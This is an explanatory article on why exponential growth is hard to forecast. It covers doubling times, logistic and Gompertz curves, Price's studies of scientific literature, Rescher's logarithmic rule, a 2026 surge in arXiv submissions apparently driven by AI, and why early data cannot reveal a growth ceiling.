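# Why exponential growth in knowledge is hard to forecast, and what that means for claims that AI is near a breakthrough

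## What is exponential growth, and how does it end?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The output of science, the performance of many technologies and some measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do have grown this way for long stretches. Forecasts that AI will reach a breakthrough by a certain year often rely on extrapolation, which means projecting a past trend into the future. Extrapolating exponential growth is risky because such growth must eventually slow in the physical world, and early data reveal little about when.

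### Growth by a constant percentage

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, start their account of growth with 100 publications and a growth rate of 10% a year. A year later there are 110, and a year after that 121. The second increase is 11 rather than 10 because the same 10% now applies to a larger total. In general, a quantity that starts at y₀ and grows exponentially has, after a time t, the size

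y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

where e is the constant 2.718… and k is the growth rate, reckoned continuously rather than once a year. For a yearly growth rate g, k equals ln(1 + g), so 10% a year gives a k of about 0.095.

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Setting y(t) to twice y₀ and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

Doubling time doesn't depend on the starting amount. At 10% growth a year, going from 100 publications to 200 takes 7.3 years, and so does going from one million to two million. For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage.

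| Doublings | Multiple of the starting amount | Years needed at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 72.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 145.5 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 218.2 |

Exponential growth can be slow, as the last column shows, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "very fast". A quantity growing at 10% a year needs most of a human lifetime to increase a thousandfold. At 1% a year it needs about 70 years to double once. Exponential growth is peculiar because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones put together. Going from 512 to 1,024 adds 512, while going from 1 to 512 added only 511.

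On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot up at the end, wherever the graph stops. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion because equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line starts to flatten, the percentage growth rate has fallen, even though the quantity may still be rising by more each year than ever before.

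### S-curves, ceilings and damping

OpenStax's *Exponential and Logarithmic Models*, a chapter of a free mathematics textbook, describes a writer who produces one line on the first day and plans to double the daily output for a month. The first week is easy, with only 64 lines due on the seventh day. But on the thirty-first day, the writer must produce about a billion. The doubling will stop long before then, and the only open question is what the curve of daily output will look like as it does.

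The usual answer is an S-curve, which is any curve that first accelerates and later levels off. The level at which it flattens out is its ceiling, and the moment when it stops accelerating and begins to slow is its inflection point. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe such curves ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve) as the product of a growth term and a damping term:

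growth per unit of time = k · H(y) · y

Without H(y), this would be exponential growth, in which the increase is proportional to the size already reached. The damping term H(y) starts at 1, where it has no effect, and falls to 0 as the quantity y nears the ceiling. Damping can come from almost anything that gets scarcer or harder as y grows, such as food, money, customers who have not yet bought, or problems that are still easy to solve.

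The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve. Its damping term is as simple as it could be: H(y) = 1 − y/L, where L is the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling the percentage growth rate has lost a tenth of its original value; at 90% it has lost nine tenths. Solving the equation gives

y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−kt)), with a = (L − y₀) / y₀

and the inflection point falls at exactly half the ceiling.

An influenza outbreak, another of the textbook's examples, shows where the two terms come from. The illness spreads faster as more people catch it and more slowly as fewer healthy people remain. OpenStax uses a community of 1,000 people with one initial case and a k of 0.603 per day. After ten days the logistic curve gives 294 cases, compared with 416 for an exponential with the same k. After fifteen days the logistic curve gives about 895 cases, while the exponential gives almost 8,500, more than eight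 times the community's population.

Here the ceiling is known in advance, because nobody outside the community can catch the illness. For most technologies, nobody knows the ceiling or whether growth will slow in the logistic pattern. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve that forecasters often use, reaches its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling and then approaches the ceiling more slowly than a logistic curve does. A forecaster who assumes the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, as it is on a logistic curve, will guess too low a ceiling if growth actually follows a Gompertz curve.

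A doubling time describes growth over a particular period and can change as conditions change. In a worked example from OpenStax, a herd of white-tailed deer in Kentucky doubles every three years if it has plenty to eat and no predators. But the herd in the example is already close to the number the land can feed, so the logistic equation predicts that it will fall far short of doubling in the next three years.

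### A quantity at 1% of its ceiling

Suppose a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling and is doubling every year. One forecaster assumes the doubling will continue. Another, who somehow knows the ceiling, uses a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate. Their forecasts, as percentages of the ceiling, are as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
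| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 61% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 44% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 9% |

The logistic curve reaches half the ceiling after about 6.6 years. The exponential has by then reached about 99% of the ceiling, so a forecast that extended the doubling is too high by a factor of two. Three and a half years earlier, the two forecasts differed by 7%, less than the error in many real measurements.

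The yearly gains are deceptive too. The logistic curve gains most between years 6 and 7, when it passes its inflection point and climbs by 17% of the ceiling. Progress therefore looks most impressive in absolute terms just as it begins to slow, and by then the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its original value. The yearly gains don't start to shrink until after the inflection point. Watching the growth rate could reveal the slowdown sooner, though perhaps not much sooner if the data are noisy.

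A much higher ceiling delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the quantity would start at 0.1% of it and reach the halfway point after about 10 years instead of 6.6. A tenfold mistake about the ceiling therefore moves the halfway point by only 3.3 doubling times. If doublings are quick, a forecaster with only a rough idea of the ceiling may still get a usable date, but with a doubling time of twenty years, the same mistake shifts the date by about 66 years.

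### Growth that is faster than exponential

Growth can also be faster than exponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises and doubling times shorten. On a logarithmic scale, the curve keeps getting steeper. This can happen when growth feeds on itself more strongly than in the exponential case, for instance when a technology speeds up the research that improves it.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the possibilities with one equation, in which a quantity y grows at a rate proportional to y raised to some power p. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, growth still accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential. If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. When p is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months,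 so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

Growth with ever-shorter doubling times does not always reach infinity by a finite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where Ord makes the argument, describes a neglected class of curves that outgrow every exponential but stay finite at all times. If the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, ten doublings take about 2.9 years and a hundred take about 5.2. The total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. A forecaster therefore has to know how doubling times are shrinking before predicting a date. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbola fitted to real data must also stop matching the quantity before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Faster-than-exponential growth, like exponential growth, must eventually reach a ceiling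 or change course.

### Three claims that people run together

People who argue from a growth curve often fail to distinguish three claims: that a trend has been exponential, that it will continue, and that reaching some level on it will be a breakthrough. A breakthrough here means a discovery or threshold that changes what people can do.

Suppose the energy that a type of battery stores per kilogram has doubled every five years for twenty years, from 10 units to 160. An aircraft maker announces that it will reach 640 in another ten years, and that this will be enough for an electric airliner to carry passengers across the Atlantic.

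The twenty-year record is sound, and its measurements form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But if the battery's chemistry allows no more than 400 units per kilogram, the trend will not continue to 640. The past measurements may give no sign of this limit. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling. With a ceiling of 400, such a curve would still be exponential at 160.

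Now suppose the chemistry allows far more, and the battery reaches 640 on schedule. The airliner may still never fly, even though the extrapolation was right. Perhaps a battery that dense wears out after thirty flights, or takes two days to charge. A breakthrough can also come before the battery reaches the forecast level. If an engineer finds a way to build a much lighter airframe, the crossing might succeed at 320 units, five years ahead of the forecast, even with a battery that will never get past 400.

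These claims need different kinds of evidence. Past data can settle whether the trend has been exponential. Whether it will continue depends on the damping, which may not be visible yet. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as fitting a curve to historical data and extending it into the future, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Forecasters regularly use exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves, and in the worked example above, an exponential and a logistic curve agreed closely for three years before diverging. Whether a given level of battery performance amounts to a breakthrough depends on what aircraft and airlines require, which extending the performance graph cannot show.

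The last of these gaps is easy to overlook when the quantity on the graph sounds like an ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR says that a doubling of the time horizon does not mean a doubling of the work that AI can take over. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. And a system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labour to fix. Even if a system had a time horizon of three years, we would not know whether it could do a three-year job alone or would need the same feedback from a manager as a human employee, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

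## Does scientific knowledge grow exponentially?

In the late 1940s Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist teaching applied mathematics in Singapore, took charge of his university's complete run of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. He read the volumes in order from the first, published in 1665, and piled them up as he finished. *The father of scientometrics* (Marchant, 2010) reports that he noticed each pile covered the same number of decades and was twice as tall as the one before. Almost nobody took an interest when he first announced this, according to his former students Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996) in *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*. His observation later became the starting point for the statistical study of science. But Price measured how much was published, and knowledge may not have grown at the same pace.

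### Price's forecast of saturation

*Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951) compared the growth of a broad field, physics, with that of a narrow one, the branch of algebra dealing with determinants and matrices. Price counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries, from 1900 onward and found that the total followed an exponential very closely between the two world wars. The total number of papers on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, then rose by roughly the same number each year.

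Price's formula for the early period gives about 1,160 papers by 1880. If the doubling had continued, there would have been about 67,000 by 1949, compared with about 6,000 if papers had kept being added at the 1880 rate. A forecast extrapolated from those first 120 years would have been too high by a factor of more than ten.

Price thought of a young field as unexplored territory, where each discovery stimulates others and draws in more people. Later the research front moves elsewhere, and the number of researchers in the field stays constant. Science as a whole can keep growing exponentially if new researchers join newer fields. Price was confident enough to forecast that the number of research physicists, or the size of a scientific library, would grow a little less than fourfold in twenty years.

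By 1963, when he published *Little Science, Big Science*, Price was more interested in how the growth would end. He now put the doubling time of science at 10 to 15 years. The book's best-known line is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, which follows from the doubling time. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, a 45-year career spans three doublings, so seven eighths of all scientists in history started work during those 45 years. A review that year in The New York Review of Books pointed out that this had been true from the beginning, so it doesn't show that the present is special.

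Price also used arithmetic to argue that scientific growth had a ceiling. Science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries. Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes* includes his calculation that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", and that society would have to spend twice as much money on them as it had. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at Price's rates, so he said "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. He concluded that growth had to become logistic. Merton and Garfield, in their *Foreword* to the 1986 edition, stress that this change mattered more to him than the exponential growth.

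He was tentative about the date. In a passage that Pendlebury quotes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wrote that it was "just possible" that growth had slowed and was about to stop. He also did not insist that growth would follow a smooth logistic curve. It might swing wildly as it neared the ceiling, or conditions might change and a new curve might start from the level where the old one had flattened.

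Two years later, Price was more definite. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) described the most developed nations as "fast approaching saturation" in literature, manpower and money. Price wrote that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further behind the old trend since about 1950. A logistic curve takes about three doubling times to pass from free growth to saturated growth, however high the ceiling. He therefore expected a "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern in these countries between 1980 and 1995, 30 to 45 years after 1950. But he thought growth in developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual pace.

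### Growth since 1950

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz tested these ideas on four large publication databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic. The longest series runs from 1670 to 2018. A single exponential curve fitted to all four gives growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years.

Bornmann and colleagues then compared this curve with a logistic curve and with chains of exponentials, in which the growth rate can change at dates estimated from the data. They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion, which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and only the differences between scores matter.

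| Model | All publications | Life sciences | Physical and technical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 2,019 | 2,693 | 3,346 |
| One logistic curve | 2,206 | 2,724 | 3,331 |
| Two exponentials in a row | 67 | 2,309 | 3,252 |
| Three | −360 | −190 | 366 |
| Four | −550 | −316 | 76 |
| Five | −550 | 1,478 | 12 |

For all publications, the logistic curve did worse than even the single exponential. In the physical and technical sciences it did slightly better, but the chains beat both by a wide margin. The historical growth rate rose, fell and rose again, which no logistic curve can do:

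| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to about 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| About 1809 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| About 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since about 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Bornmann and colleagues connect these periods with industrialisation, the depressions and world wars, and the long expansion after 1945, though they did not test those explanations. Some of the segments for individual fields look doubtful. For example, the best model for the physical and technical sciences shows the literature shrinking between 1936 and 1943, which is impossible for a running total.

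Price's forecast for the world held up. The literature has doubled every 14 years since about 1952, within his range of 10 to 15 and faster than in the seventy years before. His forecast that growth would saturate in the leading countries looks much worse, at least in Britain, the only country the team examined separately. British publications grew by 6.80% a year until 1959, by 8.65% until 1983 and by 6.42% after that. Even the slower rate since 1983 means a doubling about every 11 years, long after he expected saturation.

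The team rejected the logistic curve only as a single curve spanning the whole period. They considered a chain of S-curves implausible but didn't test it, so Price's idea that a new curve starts where an old one flattens remains open. The study also used cumulative totals, which hide recent changes. If the number of papers published each year had stayed at its 2004 level, the total in 2018 would have been only about 15% below the exponential curve.

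The choice of period also affects forecasts. Over fifty years, the literature would grow 7.5-fold at the long-run average of 4.10% a year and 12-fold at the postwar rate, though both rates come from the same data.

### The jump in papers in 2026

Those counts end before AI systems could draft a paper. Contaldi (2026) looked at monthly submissions to arXiv, an online archive where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers without waiting for peer review. Submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades, then sped up twice. The first acceleration began around 2022 and came entirely from computer science, because AI research was booming. In other fields, submissions kept growing at about 8% a year through 2025, even though ChatGPT and similar systems were already widely used.

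The second acceleration began between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after companies released AI models that can work through long tasks on their own. From January to September 2026, arXiv received 30% more papers than in the same months of 2025, compared with average annual growth of 10% between 1997 and 2022. September's 40,363 submissions were a record. Mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

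The case for AI as the cause rests on the timing and on which fields grew most, because Contaldi did not try to detect AI-written text. Mathematics and statistics, where a researcher can produce a whole paper at a desk, rose furthest above their earlier trends. In particle physics, theorists posted 21.6% more papers over the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, while experimenters, whose growth had slowed, posted 10.6% more. A change in the formal sciences in early 2026 that was unrelated to AI could produce the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no such change.

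Prolific authors explain little of the jump. The number of different people who authored a mathematics paper in September rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for two thirds of the growth. The world can't have trained that many new mathematicians in a year, so people who would otherwise have posted nothing that month presumably finished a paper. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that this decision sharpened the debate about protecting the quality of the literature. The limit had little visible effect at first. By 23 October, submissions for the month were already 14% above the total for all of October 2025.

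Extrapolating from mathematics gives absurd results. If submissions to arXiv in mathematics kept doubling every year, mathematicians would post 8.4 million papers in September 2036 alone. *Monthly Submissions* (2026), arXiv's own count, lists just under 3 million papers in all subjects from the archive's start to March 2026. ArXiv is also a small part of the literature. Microsoft Academic already listed 212 million items, including patents, in January 2019, so even a large jump on arXiv would barely change the worldwide total.

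Evidence from elsewhere is patchier. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a task force from the journal attributes nearly all of the rise to AI-generated writing. (The figure is reported in EdexLive's *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%*, whose headline wrongly applies it to AI use.) In biomedicine, a study found signs of AI assistance in 52% of papers from 2024 and 77% from 2025, according to a Chinese news report, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026). Methods that detect such signs can't distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one whose grammar it corrected.

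Researchers disagree about whether AI raised output before 2026. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. Authors who began using AI to write then posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not, and about 60% more on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences. But the team dated each author's adoption of AI by the first abstract their detector flagged, which is more likely to fall in a month when the author posted several papers. Critics whom Contaldi cites found that the same method produces an apparent rise in output even when the adoption dates are made up. The steady 8% growth outside computer science through 2025 also fits poorly with a large early effect.

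Kusumegi and colleagues have firmer evidence about quality. They found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers can no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of careful work. A doubling of papers in 2026 is therefore even weaker evidence of a doubling of results than it would have been in 1963, although some of the new papers may well contain results that nobody would have reached without AI.

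### From papers to important findings

Even before AI, the number of papers was a doubtful measure of knowledge. Price warned in 1951 that it is easier to measure something than to find out what one has measured. Most of the growth in papers came from an increase in the number of scientists. A study of more than 40,000 researchers, which Bornmann and colleagues cite, found that papers per scientist mostly declined over the twentieth century if credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors.

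The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a rule for converting one quantity into the other. As Academia Europaea's *Nicholas Rescher* summarises it, knowledge in a field grows with the logarithm of the volume of information:

K = c · ln(I)

Here I is the information accumulated so far, K is knowledge and c is a constant. The next paper therefore adds an amount proportional to 1/I, so it adds less when the pile is already large. If the literature grows exponentially, I = I₀ · e^(kt), and the formula becomes

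K = c · ln(I₀) + c · k · t

which is a straight line in time. Rescher, in *Epistemetrics*, named the rule after the historian Edward Gibbon and drew this consequence from it: exponential growth in the literature yields linear growth in knowledge.

Suppose a field has 1,024 papers and ten major findings. Suppose also that its literature doubles every 14 years, as the world's has since the 1950s, and that each doubling brings one more major finding. Price proposed a milder rule, that the number of good scientists grows as the square root of the number of all scientists. The third column applies Price's rule to papers.

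| Years from now | Papers | Good papers (square root) | Major findings (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 32 | 10 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 45 | 11 |
| 28 | 4,096 | 64 | 12 |
| 70 | 32,768 | 181 | 15 |
| 140 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 20 |

After 140 years the field has a thousand times as many papers and twice as many major findings. The first new finding took 1,024 additional papers, and the tenth took 524,288. Under the square-root rule, the number of good papers still grows exponentially, but it doubles every 28 years instead of every 14.

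If Rescher is right, steady progress requires exponentially growing effort. Suppose the researchers in this example held their output constant at a little over 53,000 papers a year once they had published a million in total. The next major finding would then take about 20 years, and the one after that almost 40.

It is much less clear that Rescher is right. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about logarithmic returns as a guide to research funding, notes that Rescher started from the linear output and worked back to the logarithmic rule, so the steady output isn't independent evidence for it. A proper test would need a count of important findings by people who did not know what the rule predicted. Historians may not agree on which findings are important, and a strict enough standard can make almost any field look linear.

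### More researchers for each advance

Economists have tried to get around this by choosing fields where progress can be measured. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) defines research productivity as the percentage growth of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper estimates that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

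Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. But the industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain that rate as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, on this definition, fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. For the US economy as a whole, the four economists estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

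Much depends on how research productivity is defined. If it means percentage growth per researcher, a constant number of researchers stays equally productive only by sustaining a constant growth rate, so each doubling must be as easy as the last. If it meant transistors added per researcher, productivity in chip research would have risen sharply, since the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a million-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. And if each doubling counts as one advance, chip research appears to follow Rescher's rule, with exponentially growing effort producing a steady stream of advances.

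For a forecaster, the 18-fold increase in researchers matters more than whether the growth is called exponential. The straight line on the logarithmic scale depended on the industry continuing to hire. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1970s level, each doubling would probably have taken longer than the last. Steady growth in output can therefore hide a steep rise in inputs, and anyone who extrapolates the output is also assuming that the inputs will keep rising, or that research tools will take over enough of the work to make up the difference.

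### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Another way to look for important findings is to examine how later researchers cite a paper. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it but not the earlier work it built on, meaning it has displaced that work, and close to −1 if they usually cite both, meaning it has consolidated existing knowledge. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field studied.

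*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reported decline to the many papers whose reference lists are missing from the databases. A single later citation gives such a paper the maximum disruption score of 1, because the database lists no predecessors that later papers could also cite. Missing lists are more common among older papers, so they raise the early averages and make disruptiveness appear to fall sharply afterwards.

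Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave out papers without references, and that it also appears in the critics' own regression. Missing references plausibly account for much of the original fall, since papers without references get a perfect score, which weighs heavily in an average that is otherwise close to zero. The rest of the decline may still be real.

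Park, Leahey and Funk found in their original study that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed roughly constant while the literature multiplied, so a fall in average disruptiveness would not mean fewer important discoveries. If the number per year is constant, the total grows linearly, much as Rescher supposed. But papers with missing reference lists could distort this count too.

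## Why do early data not show when growth will slow?

Price had three centuries of records when he forecast that science in the leading countries would saturate, but British publications kept doubling well past his dates. A longer record might not have helped him, because data from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about its ceiling or inflection point, and measurement error easily obscures what there is. Early data are enough only to estimate the growth rate fairly well.

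### Damping is almost invisible at first

Written with y′ for the increase per unit of time, the logistic equation is

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Multiplying out gives

y′ = k · y − k · y²/L

The ceiling L appears only in the second term. When the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, the second term is 1% of the first, so estimating L requires detecting a 1% shortfall in growth. For a quantity that initially doubles every 12 months, the second term lengthens the doubling time as follows.

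| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.1 months | 6.6 years |
| 5% | 12.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 15 months | 2 years |
| 33% | 18 months | 1 year |
| 50% | 24 months | 0 |

When the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling, its doubling time is only about 40 days longer than at the start. Over the preceding year it grew by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, a shortfall of 5%. If each measurement is typically off by 10%, the ratio of two measurements is typically off by about 14%, so the shortfall is too small to distinguish from measurement error. Even a forecaster who noticed it could explain it just as well by a constant doubling time of 13 months and no ceiling.

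If measurements were exact and growth were certain to be logistic, the problem would vanish. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three points determine it. For three measurements at equal intervals, the ceiling is given by

1/L = (z₁z₃ − z₂²) / (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂), where z = 1/y

If a quantity starts at 1, initially doubles every year and follows a logistic curve to a ceiling of 100, it reaches 1.9802 after one year and 3.8835 after two. These three values are enough to calculate the ceiling, but the calculation depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 0.2575 and 0.2550, so a tiny error in either changes the result a lot. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the estimated ceiling is 49. If it is 0.5% too high, the estimate is 206. If it is 1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling, because the growth rate appears to rise slightly.

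An exponential can closely match a logistic curve all the way to the inflection point. Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, has illustrated this by comparing the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose ceiling is 1, with the exponential 0.51 · e^(0.69x).

| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
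| 0 (inflection point) | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.017 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.027 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.042 |

Up to the inflection point, the two curves are never more than 2% of the ceiling apart, but three units later the exponential is more than four times as high as the logistic. Whether early data can distinguish them depends on the kind of measurement error. At x = −5 the exponential is more than twice the logistic value, so measurements accurate to within a few percent of their own size would show the logistic curve flattening on a logarithmic scale. Errors of a fixed size, such as 2% of the ceiling, would hide the difference.

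### Attempts to recover a known ceiling

One test is to generate data from a logistic curve, add noise and see whether fitting software can recover the ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook (2025) used a curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. He sampled it at 16 random times and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Times sampled | Share of the ceiling reached by the end | Range of fitted ceilings |
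|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 12% | no result |
| −5 to 0 | 50% | no result |
| −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

In the first two cases, the software stopped without converging on an answer. Even when the data reached 88% of the ceiling, some fits overestimated the ceiling by 70%. Generating more data points narrowed the ranges in the last two cases but did not fix the problem in the others.

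Cook's noise of 0.05 is more than seven times the height of the curve at time −5, and many real measurements are more precise than that. But a reader who commented on the post tried 10,000 observations from the early part of the curve and still could estimate only the growth rate well, with a 90% interval from 0.91 to 1.01 around the true value of 1. The ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained uncertain because a curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point begins in nearly the same way.

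Constance Crozier had run a similar simulation in 2020, refitting an S-curve by least squares each time a new noisy point arrived. The fits were very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle of the curve, even with more than 40 points. They matched the right curve only once the data began to level off.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from only five noisy points, the last at 27% of the ceiling. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine data with a prior, an assumption made beforehand about which values are plausible. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, their estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate.

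These averages are less impressive than they look. The prior treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average was already 1 before any data were added. It also excluded every ceiling above 2, where the worst errors would have been. Sandberg and colleagues warn that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

Statisticians call an unknown identifiable if data can single out its value. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applies a logistic model to 22 simulated observations from the first five days of growth and finds that only the growth rate is identifiable. Adding data from the middle of the curve makes the ceiling identifiable in principle, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that in practice the range of values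 compatible with such data is still extremely wide. Late data fix the ceiling but contain little information about the initial growth rate.

### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, found that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. To compensate, he recommends in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) making several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the highest ceiling. Even with this correction, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

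Modis is more optimistic about the method than Cook. He and a colleague ran 40,000 simulated fits and concluded that if the data cover half the curve, with errors of about 10% per point, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one 95% of the time. Modis and Cook probably disagree largely because they assumed different-sized errors at the start of the curve. Modis's 20% margin also holds only if growth is logistic.

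Sales of new products show the same bias. Marketing researchers often use the Bass model, an S-curve that distinguishes people who buy on their own initiative from people who imitate earlier buyers. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the model to twelve innovations as more data became available. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated final number rose by about 5%, so the estimated ceiling kept rising as adoption approached it. Even in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low.

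Sandberg and colleagues suggest that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, because the current level is the only scale available. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so these estimates put the inflection point at about the present. When the researchers simulated an epidemic person by person, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real one arrived around day 20. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

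They therefore advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong damping from the start. But the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) describes fits to home solar installations that became stable only after monthly installations had peaked, about 16 months before the end of the data. Before the peak, the errors ran in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study of such models, so raising every estimate by a fixed amount would not have corrected them.

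### Nobody knows the form of the damping

All these tests assume that the forecaster has chosen the right family of curves. Armstrong came to think that this assumption hid a more serious problem than noise. Growth can slow in countless ways, and the logistic curve describes only one of them. Fitting a logistic curve assumes that damping increases in proportion to the level reached. If that is wrong, the fitted ceiling comes from the assumption rather than the data.

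Sandberg and colleagues use S-curves that stay exponential up to half their ceiling. The damping term for these curves is H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where y is the growing quantity and L is its ceiling. The next table applies this term to a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
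| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 20 | 174 | 256 |
| 10 | 20 | 198 | 1,024 |

In year 3, no one could tell these futures apart, even with unlimited perfect measurements, because the three curves are identical until then. Real damping may rarely start so abruptly, but many obstacles have no effect until growth reaches them. For example, the size of a warehouse doesn't limit how much stock a company can add until the warehouse is full.

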